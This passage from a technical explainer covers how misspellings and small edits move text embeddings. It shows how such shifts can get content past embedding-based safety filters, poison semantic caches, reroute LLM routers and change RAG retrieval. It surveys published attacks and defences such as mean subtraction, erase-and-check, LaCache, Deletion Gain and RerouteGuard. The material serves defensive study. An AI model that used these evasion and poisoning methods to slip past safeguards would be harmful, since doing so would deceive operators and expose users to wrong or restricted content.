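A filter in front of a chatbot may come from a different developer and use a different tokenizer. In the example above, the filter might receive gar, d, r, n while the chatbot receives g, ard, rn. Research from 2025 found that how vulnerable a classifier is to altered spellings depends on its type of tokenizer.

Tokenizers also differ in what they discard before they split a word. Some convert everything to lowercase, so unusual capitals make no difference to them. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) tested embedding models on altered versions of factual claims and found that changed capitals caused large losses in models that distinguish "apple" from "Apple", and little or no loss in the others. Some tokenizers also strip accents. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that added accents misled RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, almost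 every time. They misled BERT in at most 13% of cases because its tokenizer strips them. When the researchers removed accents before the text reached RoBERTa, the rate for that model fell to between 5% and 17%.

Two models given identical tokens may still differ in how well they recover the intended word. Tao and colleagues found that generative language models handled wrong characters better than embedding models did, although the two groups required different metrics. A chatbot may therefore follow a misspelled request that its filter has misjudged. The operator could correct the spelling and give both programs the corrected text, but any mistake in the correction would then also affect the chatbot's answer.

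### Misspelled search queries

Researchers have studied misspellings most thoroughly in dense retrieval, where the query's embedding determines which documents a user gets. In *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) showed that small typos greatly reduced retrieval quality and traced the main cause to BERT's tokenizer.

The same year, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas tested which words matter most when misspelled. They used a BERT-based retriever, 8.8 million passages and 6,980 questions from Bing's search logs. A program gave each word a 20% chance of a typo. In one test it could alter any word. In another it skipped common words such as "the" and "was", and in a third it altered only phrases that also appeared in the passage with the answer, typically names. The table gives the share of relevant passages that the retriever placed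 in its first 50 results, before and after the researchers trained it to handle typos.

| Words with typos | Original retriever | After typo training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 73.9% |
| Any | 46.5% | 63.2% |
| All but common words | 39.0% | 56.2% |
| Phrases shared with the answer | 34.2% | 50.8% |

The training recovered 62% of the loss when typos could fall anywhere, but only 42% when they fell on phrases shared with the answer. Performance was also worse for words that rarely appeared in the training questions. This helps explain the trouble with names, since new questions often contain names that appeared rarely or never in training. Deleting the misspelled word worked nearly as well as the training when the word was unimportant, but was worse than leaving the typo in when the word was important.

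Retrievers trained to handle typos may recover less well from real typos than from artificial ones. In *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024) tested retrievers on 60 misspelled queries that people had typed and on corrected versions of the same queries. They scored the first ten results on a scale that rewards relevant passages near the top. The ordinary retriever scored 0.677 on the corrected queries and 0.264 on the misspelled ones. The best retriever trained to handle typos scored 0.426 on the misspelled queries, recovering 39% of the loss. With artificial typos and a slightly different score, the same method recovered 63%. The gap between 39% and 63% is large, but 60 queries are too few to be conclusive.

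Newer retrievers often build on large language models instead of BERT. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) misspelled one keyword per query and measured how much the quality of the first ten results fell. On the Bing questions, quality fell by about 42% for Contriever, an older BERT-style retriever, and by 6% to 12% for three general-purpose retrievers based on large language models. Exposure to messy web text during training may explain the difference, though Li and colleagues say their results do not establish this. In *When Claims Evolve*, embedding models built on the language model Mistral 7B were also more robust to typos and dialect than those built on BERT or T5, another older model.

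Two retrievers specialised in complex reasoning, DIVER and ReasonEmbed, still lost about 27%. ReasonEmbed is built on Qwen3, the same model family used by one of the three sturdier retrievers, so the base model can't explain the whole difference. Specialised training may have undone some of the original robustness. An operator would benefit from rerunning a typo test after adapting a retriever to a new task.

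### Misspellings that people write themselves

Most of these experiments insert, delete, swap or replace letters at random, but people who misspell on purpose usually want others to recognise the word, and often to get the joke. Le and colleagues extracted more than 600,000 such spellings from 18 million sentences that people had posted or typed into search engines. They call both the method and the collection ANTHRO. The method groups words that sound alike and differ by only a few letters, on the theory that a misspelling with the right sound usually keeps its meaning. For example, readers easily recognise "republikan".

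The collection contains stretched words such as "dirrrty", words broken up with hyphens, spellings by sound, and capitals that highlight a second word inside the first. People invent these spellings as they go, so no short list of rules covers them all. Programs tend to produce spellings that people are less likely to use. Le and colleagues took five offensive words and checked which misspelled versions at least 50 Reddit commenters had used. ANTHRO's versions met this threshold 82% of the time, compared with 52% for TextBugger, a program that imitates typos. Two other programs, which use accents and look-alike letters, produced 62 versions in total, and only one met the threshold. ANTHRO had an advantage because some of its spellings came from Reddit. But crowd workers and professional annotators also judged its spellings closer to the original meaning than TextBugger's, and more likely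 to have been written by a person.

The researchers withheld the full collection because it could be misused, and offered access case by case. Ye, Le and Lee (2023) later released a smaller public test set, *NoisyHate*. They took toxic comments from a news-comment platform and replaced one important word in each with a spelling from ANTHRO. Five crowd workers checked each of the 2,120 sentences. The researchers removed sentences in which the workers couldn't correctly locate the altered word and those the workers rated as poor, which left 1,339. The workers accepted 88.8% of the spellings that used capitals to add a second meaning, but rejected over 30% of those with missing letters or with symbols in place of letters. Many edits of these last two kinds are evidently harder to read than intended.

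NoisyHate is only partly natural, because people invented the spellings but a program chose where to put them. All its comments are toxic, so it can reveal false negatives but not false positives. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the comments with normal spelling and 67.2% of the altered ones. It did much better on two older misspelled insults, which scored 0.20 and 0.13 in the 2017 study by Hosseini and colleagues but 0.88 and 0.86 when Ye and colleagues tried them in 2022. A service can learn to handle well-known misspellings and still miss many newer ones.

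### Correcting the spelling

A spelling corrector is the easiest fix to add because the filter's model doesn't have to change. Ye and colleagues tested four correctors on NoisyHate and counted how often each restored the original word.

| Corrector | Repeated letters | Missing letters | Symbols for letters | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 70% | 75% | 32% | 76% |
| pyspellchecker | 54% | 48% | 81% | 73% |
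| Bing | 41% | 53% | 43% | 63% |
| NeuSpell | 29% | 55% | 45% | 58% |

The last column also includes words with unusual capitals. All four tools score highly on these because the researchers ignored capitals when they compared the results. This inflates the overall figures, and a word counted as corrected may have lost an insult that the capitals spelled out.

Correctors usually look for dictionary words within a few edits of the misspelled one, or learn from lists of common errors. Stretched words can be too many edits away and missing from the lists. In tests by Le and colleagues, adding the corrector NeuSpell lowered the success rate of TextBugger's misspellings by 14.7 percentage points, but that of ANTHRO's by only 7.5. NeuSpell had learned from artificial errors and worked best on errors of the same kind.

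Correctors also change words that were right. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) notes that existing spelling checkers often flag "agentic", a word that AI developers had recently made popular, and that running a checker before every search takes extra computing time. Names and dialect words are also at risk. A corrector with only standard English in its dictionary might turn a Scottish gardener's "tatties" (potatoes) into "tattoos". On the forum that bans chess, it might change Mrs Rooke's surname to "rook", which could cause the filter to block a message it would otherwise have released. Ye and colleagues suggest that pyspellchecker did well partly because it always offers its best guess. That helps on a test where every sentence contains an altered word, but it would probably do harm on a forum where few sentences do.

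A search operator can leave the query unchanged and add a second search that matches short sequences of letters. "Montgomery" contains eight three-letter sequences, and the misspelling "Montegomery" shares six of them. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) uses letter sequences to match names, alongside a dense retriever that can link "OKC" to "Oklahoma City", which share no three-letter sequence. Taking 30 candidates from each search was about as accurate on average as taking 60 from the dense retriever alone, and it left fewer pairs for the slower ranking model to check. With 30 dense candidates and no letter search, accuracy fell on every test of names.

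Another option is to check text for signs of disguise without restoring it. *Broken-Token* proposes measuring the average number of characters per token, which falls sharply when a message is in a cipher or an unusual encoding. A single misspelling barely changes the average in a long text. If 600 characters normally make 120 tokens, three extra tokens lower the average only from 5.0 to about 4.9. Text in a language that was rare in the tokenizer's training data also tends to split into short tokens, so the threshold for flagging text would need checking for each language the forum allows.

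### Encoders that work with single characters

A model that processes characters or bytes one at a time doesn't group letters into larger tokens, so one wrong letter changes only one input. CharacterBERT, which Zhuang and Zuccon used, is a compromise that builds a vector for each word from its characters and passes these vectors to an otherwise ordinary BERT.

To test the idea, Tao and colleagues trained CANINE, a character-level model, in the same way as three models with conventional tokenizers. With a tenth of the characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its original performance and the others kept 49% to 55%. When words were missing instead, all four models performed similarly. The tokenizer therefore accounts for a good part of the damage. But a character-level model still has to learn that two spellings mean the same thing, and CANINE lost 30% of its performance even though it doesn't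 split words into subwords.

These models also take more computation to run or train. In *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023), training took about 31 hours with BERT and 56 with CharacterBERT on the same graphics card. A model that processes every character separately has much longer inputs, and the computation in standard attention grows with the square of the input length. At five characters per token, attention would require 25 times as many comparisons, so designers usually shorten the sequence inside the model. A search engine that switches to a new encoder must also recompute the embedding of every stored document.

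### Training on misspelled text

Developers can instead keep the tokenizer and teach the model what the fragments mean. The simplest way is to add misspelled copies to the training data. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022) misspelled each training question about half the time and kept the same correct passage. This alone raised the share of relevant passages found in the first 50 results from 46.5% to 61.7% when typos could fall on any word. Performance on questions without typos fell by less than a point.

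They then added contrastive training, which moves the embeddings of matching texts together and those of other texts apart. For a question q, a misspelled copy q′ and a set of unrelated questions q₁, q₂ and so on, the training minimises the loss

L = −log [ exp s(q, q′) / ( exp s(q, q′) + Σⱼ exp s(q, qⱼ) ) ],

where s is the similarity of two embeddings. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, as the misspelled copy becomes much more similar to the original than the unrelated questions are. Suppose the copy has a similarity of 2 and two unrelated questions have similarities of 1 and 0. The fraction is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the copy's similarity to 4 and leaves the other two unchanged, the loss falls to 0.07.

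The retriever still has to find passages, so the researchers averaged this loss with the usual one for matching questions to answers. Contrastive training without misspelled question-passage pairs scored 55.1%, lower than the simpler method. Adding those pairs to contrastive training gave the 63.2% in the table above.

Zhuang and Zuccon's "self-teaching" compares search results instead of embeddings. The retriever scores the candidate passages for both the clean question and its misspelled copy, and training reduces the difference between the two sets of scores (*On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval*, 2022). The best system in the 2024 study combined self-teaching with contrastive training on up to 40 misspelled copies per question. Going from one copy to 40 raised the share of relevant passages found in the first 1,000 results only from 88.4% to 90.2%, and processing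 the copies together took more memory.

All these methods depend on which errors developers choose to train on. Tao and colleagues found that training an embedding model on wrong characters helped it handle wrong characters but not missing words. Le and colleagues built a classifier that used only the sound of each word, and ANTHRO's spellings misled it in at most 15% of cases. Mixing in TextBugger's misspellings, which often change the sound, raised that to between 84% and 92%. A classifier trained on misspellings from news comments did better against the mixture but still failed about 70% of the time.

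Training with random typos could also teach a model to ignore differences that matter. "Bees" and "beets" are one letter apart, as are many surnames. Developers can check for this by testing the model on similar words and names it should keep separate, as well as on misspellings it should match.

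## How a small shift in an embedding crosses a filter's threshold

When a filter compares embeddings directly, simple geometry shows how far an edit must move a text's embedding to change the result.

### How far a score can move

Suppose the gardeners' forum stores one embedding, c, for the topic of chess and blocks any message whose cosine similarity to c is at least t. Many encoders scale every embedding to a length of 1, so the cosine similarity of a message q is simply the dot product q · c. If an edit changes the message's embedding to q′, the score changes by

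q · c − q′ · c = (q − q′) · c.

A dot product is never larger than the lengths of its two vectors multiplied together, and c has length 1. Therefore

|q · c − q′ · c| ≤ ‖q − q′‖ = √(2 − 2 q · q′).

The last step comes from expanding ‖q − q′‖² to q · q + q′ · q′ − 2 q · q′, where the first two terms both equal 1. In words, the score can't change by more than the distance between the old embedding and the new one.

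Suppose the threshold t is 0.80 and a message about chess scores 0.82, which puts its embedding 34.9 degrees from c. If an edit turns the embedding 3 degrees directly away from c, the angle grows to 37.9 degrees and the score falls to 0.789. The forum now releases the message, even though the old and new embeddings have a similarity of 0.9986. The table gives the same calculation for other turns.

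| Turn | Similarity of old and new embeddings | Bound on the change in score | Lowest possible new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 0.9998 | 0.017 | 0.810 |
| 2 degrees | 0.9994 | 0.035 | 0.7995 |
| 3 degrees | 0.9986 | 0.052 | 0.789 |
| 10 degrees | 0.9848 | 0.174 | 0.708 |

If a message's embedding turned 3 degrees in any direction, the forum would still block the message as long as it had originally scored more than 0.052 above the threshold. This bound is conservative. An exact calculation with angles shows that, at this threshold, the forum would still block any message that had originally scored above 0.830.

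Turning directly away from c is also the worst case. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a common size for embeddings, a 3-degree turn in a random direction would typically leave the score at about 0.819, because almost all directions are nearly at right angles to the one that leads directly away from c. Someone who can try many edits and keep the most damaging one is therefore a much greater threat than random noise. Ordinary typos fall between random noise and deliberate edits. A typo in "chess" removes evidence about chess, so it probably pushes the embedding away from c more than a random turn would.

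### From distances to letters

The bound is based on the distance between two embeddings. It can't give operators the guarantee they would like about the number of changed letters, because even one wrong letter can move the embedding a long way. If a single letter could turn an embedding by 40 degrees, even a message that matched c exactly could fall to 0.77, so no score would be safe at a threshold of 0.80.

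The filter also receives only the edited message, so it can't measure the distance to the original. By the same bound, a message scoring between 0.748 and 0.80 might have started above the threshold and lost up to 0.052, so the forum's owner could send everything in that band to a moderator. To choose the band's width, she could misspell a few hundred old posts and measure how far their embeddings move. Her measurements would reflect typical typos, but someone looking for an edit that moves the embedding further might well find one.

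### Voting on many variants

A filter that uses randomized smoothing makes many random variants of a message, classifies each one and uses the majority result. It does not need to determine how far an edit moves the embedding. In one version, each variant keeps only a random selection of the words.

Suppose a message has 20 words, each variant keeps five, and someone has replaced one word with another. Only a quarter of the possible variants contain the changed word. The other three quarters are the same as they would have been without the edit, so the share of variants that the filter blocks can't change by more than 25 percentage points. If it blocks over 75% of the variants of the original, it must also block a majority of the variants of the edited message. For a message of n words, with m kept and k replaced, the largest possible change in the share is

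1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m words out of n. With two replaced words, the largest change is 45 points, so the filter has to block about 95% of the original's variants. With three it is 60 points, and no majority is large enough.

This guarantee holds however far the embeddings move, but the filter must classify hundreds of variants instead of one message. It also works from only five words at a time, which may not be enough to distinguish a chess queen from a queen bee. Because the filter tests only a sample of the possible variants, it has to estimate the share it would block, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. This version also assumes that the editor replaced words without adding or removing any.

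Another method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on a message and a fixed set of shortened versions, and blocks the message if the filter flags any of them. To guard against up to 20 words added at the end, it checks the full message and the 20 versions made by removing the last one to 20 words. If someone has padded a forbidden message this way, one of these versions is the message without its padding, so the method blocks the padded message whenever the filter would block the unpadded one.

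The list of versions to check grows quickly when the extra words could be anywhere. There are 161,700 ways to remove three words from a 100-word message. Each version checked also adds another chance of a false positive. If the filter wrongly blocked 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, checking 21 versions would raise the false positive rate to 19%. The real increase would be smaller because the versions resemble each other, but the filter's owner would still have to accept more false positives or raise the threshold.

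### Trained classifiers

Instead of storing an embedding for each forbidden topic, many filters train a linear classifier on the embeddings of labelled examples. It computes

z = w · q + b

and blocks the message when z is at least 0. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The similarity filter is the special case where w = c and b = −t, and the same reasoning gives a similar bound:

|z − z′| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖q − q′‖.

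The embedding's distance from the boundary between blocking and releasing is therefore |z| / ‖w‖. Users and operators usually receive a probability instead. Logistic regression, a common linear classifier, calculates this probability as 1 / (1 + e^−z).

That probability can be a misleading measure of safety. Two classifiers could both give a message z = 1, or a probability of 0.73. In the first, ‖w‖ is 20, so a 3-degree turn can lower z by up to 1.05 and the probability to 0.49, which is enough for the message to get through. In the second, ‖w‖ is 5, and the same turn can't bring the probability below 0.68. A developer could also multiply w and b by ten, which would push every probability closer to 0 or 1 without moving the boundary, so the same edits would still get through.

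Classifiers with several layers have no single w. A similar bound applies if we replace ‖w‖ with the steepest slope of the score anywhere in the space, but that slope is hard to compute exactly, and estimates of it are often too large to be useful.

### Why embeddings crowd together

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, but most pairs of ordinary texts fall within a small part of that range. *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this on Wikipedia entries by comparing the average similarity between unrelated entries with the average similarity between an entry and its simplified version, which has roughly the same meaning.

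| Encoder | Unrelated texts | Text and simplified version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| sentence-t5-base | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| jina-embeddings-v2-base-en | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

A threshold of 0.80 would be useless with the first encoder, where two unrelated texts score 0.81 on average. With the last encoder, the same threshold would be fairly strict. An operator who changes encoders therefore has to choose a new threshold.

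Over a large collection, the average dot product between text embeddings equals the squared length of the mean embedding. On sentence-t5-base that average is about 0.71, so the mean embedding has a length of about √0.71 = 0.84. Every embedding therefore consists largely of this shared vector, plus a smaller part that varies between texts and carries the information a filter needs.

Training does little to remove the shared part because the contrastive loss described for misspelled questions depends only on the differences between similarities. If every similarity rose by 0.5, the top and bottom of the fraction would grow by the same factor and the loss would stay the same. This doesn't matter for a search engine, which only needs to put results in the right order, but it does matter for a filter with a fixed threshold. It is less clear why the shared direction arises, and Liang and colleagues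 offer only a tentative analogy with physics.

When embeddings are crowded together, a filter has little room to set its threshold. A 3-degree turn can change cosine similarity by at most 0.052, which is about a fifth of the gap between unrelated texts and texts with the same meaning on sentence-t5-base, and about a tenth on nomic-embed-text-v1. This comparison somewhat overstates the danger, because an edit may also move an embedding less when all the embeddings are close together. Even so, Liang and colleagues found that edits exploiting the direction the embeddings share could make embedding-based safeguards perform little better than guessing.

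### Subtracting the mean

Their repair removes the shared part. The operator estimates the mean embedding ē from a sample of ordinary texts, subtracts it from every embedding e, and scales the result back to length 1:

ẽ = (e − ē) / ‖e − ē‖.

About 100 texts were enough for a good estimate of the direction. Under the simplifying assumption that every text is equally similar to the mean, an old similarity s becomes (s − 0.71) / 0.29 on sentence-t5-base. Unrelated texts drop from 0.71 to 0, and texts with the same meaning drop from 0.96 to 0.86. On nomic-embed-text-v1, the new similarities are 0 and 0.84, so the two encoders now have almost the same scale.

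The wider gap isn't an improvement in itself, because the calculation also magnifies the effect of an edit. The benefit comes from ignoring movement along the shared direction, since such movement changes a text's similarity to almost everything and indicates little about its topic. A linear classifier gains even less from the subtraction, because training can achieve the same thing by choosing a different b, so any lasting benefit there has to come from the rescaling.

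Liang and colleagues tested the repair on sentence-t5-base with three classifiers trained to recognize harmful text. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. The repair reversed most, and sometimes all, of the drop in AUC caused by their edits. It also raised the AUC on unedited text. Standardization, which also divides each coordinate by its usual spread, gave little protection and sometimes lowered the AUC. This is probably because ordinary texts vary very little along the shared direction, so dividing by that small spread magnifies any unusual movement along it.

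These results come from one encoder, and the researchers didn't test edits designed to get around the repair. But the repair takes almost no effort to try, doesn't require retraining the encoder and seems to help on ordinary text too. To use it, an operator would have to convert all the stored embeddings, retrain any classifier that uses them and reset the thresholds.

### Caches that reuse answers

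Semantic caches rely on a similarity threshold alone. They store the questions people ask a chatbot along with its answers. If a new question is similar enough to a stored one, the cache returns the old answer, so the chatbot doesn't have to generate a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer such caches on their cloud platforms.

Two questions that need different answers can get too high a similarity score. "When should I prune my apple tree?" and "When should I prune my plum tree?" differ by one word, but gardeners usually prune apples in winter and plums in summer. "What's the best month to cut back an apple?" needs the same answer as the first question but shares fewer words with it. If the plum question scores 0.94 against the first question and the reworded apple question scores 0.91, any threshold low enough to accept the reworded question also accepts the plum question.

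In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when nobody is tampering. They replayed three large collections of prompts through a cache with a threshold of 0.90. Only 15.8% of the matches were valid for prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, compared with 14.2% for search queries and 53.3% for classification tasks. The threshold was probably too low for the encoder, which was from the e5 family, since e5-base-v2 gives even unrelated texts an average similarity of 0.69. A higher threshold would also exclude some good matches, though.

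The overlap occurs because an encoder keeps mainly what helps it recognize similar meanings. A small condition, such as the kind of tree, may barely affect the embedding but change the answer completely. No calculation on the two embeddings can recover a detail the encoder has discarded.

An attacker can exploit this by getting a wrong answer stored under a question that resembles other people's. Those people then receive the wrong answer with no further check by the chatbot. In August and September 2026, two research groups published defences against this kind of poisoning. Both defences use information beyond the two question embeddings.

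### Comparing the start of the answers

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the August defence. When a new question matches a stored one, a small language model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer. LaCache compares the embedding of those tokens with the embedding of the stored answer's first 20 tokens, and reuses the stored answer only if these are also similar. An attacker can word a question freely but has much less control over what the chatbot would say to somebody else.

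The paper proves that LaCache detects poisoned entries with high probability under two main assumptions: the wrong answer must differ substantially in meaning from the right one, and the difference must appear early. In the tests, the first assumption held for more than 95% of the wrong answers, though with one of the two encoders many exceeded the required distance only slightly. The openings of the right and wrong answers also differed about as much as the full answers did. That comparison covers fewer than half of the pairs, because in the others at least one answer was 20 tokens or shorter.

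With the default models, the cache had returned 80% to 97% of the successfully poisoned entries, depending on the type of attack. LaCache reduced this to between 0% and 4% for three types and 14% for the fourth. It also rejected some good matches, so the share of honest rewordings that got a stored answer fell from 100% to 93%, or from 95% to 85% with a smaller encoder. When the chatbot's answers varied more at random, the default system reused answers for 88% of these rewordings. The check took about 69 milliseconds per query, and the researchers estimated that the cache kept 73% to 97% of its computing savings.

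The guarantee doesn't cover answers that are only slightly wrong, such as one with the right wording but the wrong month. It also fails if an answer starts correctly and goes wrong later. In a test of this second case, 34 poisoned entries got through, which was about half of the successfully poisoned entries and 17% of all attempts. In 29 of the 34, the reader would have received the correct answer first, often followed by something that contradicted it.

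### Removing parts of the stored question

The September defence, from Zhang and colleagues, examines the stored question instead. They observed that poisoned entries tend to combine a rewording of the ordinary question with extra text that produces the wrong answer. Removing the extra text should make the stored question more similar to the new one, whereas shortening an unpoisoned question usually makes it less similar.

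Their main measure, Deletion Gain, is the largest increase in similarity that the cache can get by shortening the stored question k:

DG(k, q) = max cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q)).

Here q is the new question, s is any of the shortened versions, and E gives the embedding of a text. If an unpoisoned stored question scores 0.95 and its best shortened version scores 0.93, its Deletion Gain is −0.02. If a poisoned question scores 0.91 and rises to 0.97 when the extra text is removed, its Deletion Gain is 0.06.

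The start of the extra text is unknown, so the cache tries many cuts, none of which has to be exact. If a shortened version is within a distance of 0.04 of the exact rewording, the bound at the start of this section means its similarity to the new question is at most 0.04 lower. The Deletion Gain in the example would then still be at least 0.02.

Harmless instructions can also produce a positive Deletion Gain. For example, removing "please answer briefly" from a question makes it more similar to a question without those words. A second check therefore looks for traces of the removed text in the stored answer, and the cache rejects the match only if both checks flag it. On harmless questions with such instructions, Deletion Gain alone rejected 48% to 94% of valid matches, while the two checks together rejected 6% to 13%.

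Zhang and colleagues compared their method with several others on about 2,400 poisoned entries. They set each method to reject about 5% of valid matches. The table shows the share of poisoned entries each method blocked.

| Defence | Short, fluent questions | Questions with an added wrong answer | Machine-optimized text | Added time per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher similarity threshold | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% | none |
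| Erase-and-check | 30.0% | 45.4% | 100% | 57 ms |
| LaCache | 39.3% | 36.8% | 100% | 109 ms |
| Language model as judge | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion Gain with answer check | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% | 0.02 ms |

Erase-and-check did poorly on the fluent questions partly because it used a classifier for harmful content, and a wrong fact about plum trees isn't harmful in that sense. LaCache did much worse here than in its own developers' tests. Many of the wrong answers in this comparison were worded like the right ones, a case its guarantee doesn't cover. The comparison also comes from the developers of a rival method, so an independent test would be more reliable than either set of figures.

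Deletion Gain is fast because the cache embeds the shortened versions of a question when it first stores the question. This adds 11 to 104 kilobytes to each entry. With three other encoders, the method blocked 71% to 80% of the short, fluent questions. On the real prompts from LMArena and the other two collections, it rejected 5.0% to 5.9% of valid matches.

The method assumes that the chatbot answers every plain rewording of a question correctly, since otherwise an attacker wouldn't need any extra text. It also assumes that the cache stores the whole request, which rules out conversations where an earlier message affects the answer. Zhang and colleagues tried several attacks designed to evade the method. One reduced the share of blocked entries to 33%, but most of the entries that got through had harmless answers, and only 2.5% of the attempts succeeded. The most successful attack, which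 assumed that the attacker knew the victim's exact question, worked in 8.7% of cases, down from 58.7% without the defence.

The forum's owner could apply the idea to her chess filter by comparing parts of each long post with her stored chess messages. The filter would then more easily find an invitation to play chess at the end of three paragraphs about compost. The cache studies didn't test this use, and it would probably produce more false positives, since each added comparison is another chance for a harmless phrase to score too high.

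### Model routers and perplexity

Model routers, which send easy prompts to a cheap language model and difficult ones to an expensive model, also depend on a threshold. A router typically estimates the probability that the expensive model would give a better answer, and chooses that model if the probability reaches the threshold. Operators often set the threshold so that a certain share of prompts, such as half, goes to the expensive model.

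When a router's scores are close together, a tiny change in them can redirect most of the prompts. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a router that compares each prompt's embedding with those of earlier prompts. On school maths problems, added text raised the router's scores by an average of only 1.6 percentage points but sent 89.6% of the prompts meant for the cheap model to the expensive one.

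One proposed defence is to reject text that looks unnatural, as measured by its perplexity. A language model assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

exp( −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ ).

If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Strings of unrelated words tend to have higher perplexity than ordinary sentences. The filter takes little compute because a small, old model is good enough to calculate perplexity.

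In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter on altered maths problems. With the threshold at 55, it caught 97% of the altered problems aimed at one router and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. When the added text was fluent, it caught none. The result varied with the added text. Over ten examples for each of four routers, the average AUC was between 0.66 and 0.71 on maths problems and between 0.50 and 0.55 on two other sets of questions, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

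*RerouteGuard* includes average perplexities that help explain the failure.

| Type of prompt | Unaltered | With garbled text added | With natural-sounding text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 26.5 | 74.4 | 32.5 |
| School maths problems | 38.6 | 113.0 | 44.4 |
| Open-ended questions | 49.2 | 330.8 | 51.7 |

Natural-sounding additions raised perplexity by 2.5 to 6 points, less than the difference between question types. Unaltered open-ended questions had a higher average perplexity than altered multiple-choice questions, so no single threshold would suit both.

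Perplexity checks also did little to protect caches. In the comparison by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, a check that measured how well the two questions fitted together blocked 42.5% of the machine-optimized entries and less than 5% of the fluent ones. In the *LaCache* experiments, where the attack text was deliberately fluent, the cache still returned 65% to 97% of the poisoned entries after a perplexity check.

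An operator could instead ask a large language model whether each prompt looks natural, or have it paraphrase the prompt before routing. Either option adds a call to another model, which can cost as much as the router saves. Shafran and colleagues also suggest identifying users who reach the expensive model unusually often and setting a separate threshold for them. But some of those users will have difficult questions, and an attacker can open new accounts.

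RerouteGuard is a small detector that compares each prompt with several normal ones and takes a majority vote. The RerouteGuard paper reports that it detected over 99% of altered prompts, and the introduction gives an average false positive rate below 2.5%. The detector was trained on known attacks, so it may do less well against a new kind.

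## How an edited query changes which documents are retrieved

A search engine ranks documents against each other instead of using a fixed threshold, so an edit to the query changes the results only if it changes the documents' order.

### The margin at the cut-off

The operator of a RAG system splits its documents into passages and stores an embedding of each one. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a question comes in, the retriever and a slower reranking model select the best k passages for the language model. Engineers call this top-k retrieval, where k is a small number such as 5.

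The margin here is the score of the lowest-ranked document retrieved minus the score of the highest-ranked document left out. Suppose the gardeners' forum has a chatbot that answers from the club's documents, and a member asks why her tomato leaves are turning yellow. The table lists invented document scores for her question and for the same question with a typo.

| Document | Original query | Edited query |
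|---|---|---|
| Yellow leaves on tomatoes | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Feeding tomatoes | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Magnesium shortage | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Yellow leaves on courgettes | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Sowing dates | 0.55 | 0.56 |

If k is 2, the margin is 0.07 and both queries retrieve the same two documents. If k is 3, the margin is only 0.01, and the typo replaces the page on magnesium with the one on courgettes. If k is 4, the margin is 0.15 and the typo again makes no difference.

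The bound on how far a single score can move extends to the gap between two documents. If their embeddings are a and b, the gap is q · (a − b), and an edit that turns q into q′ changes it by

(q − q′) · (a − b) ≤ ‖q − q′‖ ‖a − b‖.

If the unit-length embeddings of two documents, a and b, have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the distance between them is 1. An edit that turns the query embedding by 0.6 degrees in the worst direction could then close a gap of 0.01 between the two documents' similarity scores, while closing a gap of 0.07 would take a turn of at least 4 degrees.

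Editing a query can easily make two nearly identical documents swap places in the ranking, because their similarity scores are already close. This does little harm, since either document would support the same answer. Swaps do damage when the documents differ in content but are about equally similar to the query. These swaps become more likely as a collection grows, because more documents have scores close to the cut-off.

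### An open document and a restricted one

Now suppose the chatbot uses only the highest-scoring document, so k is 1, and a member asks about plot fees. The club's public notice on fees scores 0.71, and the committee's confidential draft budget scores 0.69. If she misspells a word, the notice scores 0.70 and the budget 0.72. The result she gets then depends on where the chatbot checks permissions.

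| Permission check | Original query | Edited query |
|---|---|---|
| None | Public notice | Draft budget |
| After the search | Public notice | Nothing |
| Before the search | Public notice | Public notice |

With no check, the typo gives the member an answer from the draft budget, although she wasn't trying to obtain it.

If the check runs after the search, the retriever picks the budget and the check removes it. The budget stays confidential, but the chatbot has no document left to answer from. If it fetched two candidates instead of one, the public notice would remain after the check. The number of candidates it needs depends on how much of the collection is off limits. If the member may read only one in ten of the matching documents, the chatbot has to fetch about 50 to end up with five. An empty result may also reveal that a restricted document exists, because a member who gets good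 answers on every subject except one could guess that such a document covers it.

If access is checked before the search, the retriever compares the query only with documents that the member may read. The typo lowers the notice's score from 0.71 to 0.70, but the notice still ranks first because the budget isn't among those documents.

### What edited queries did in tests

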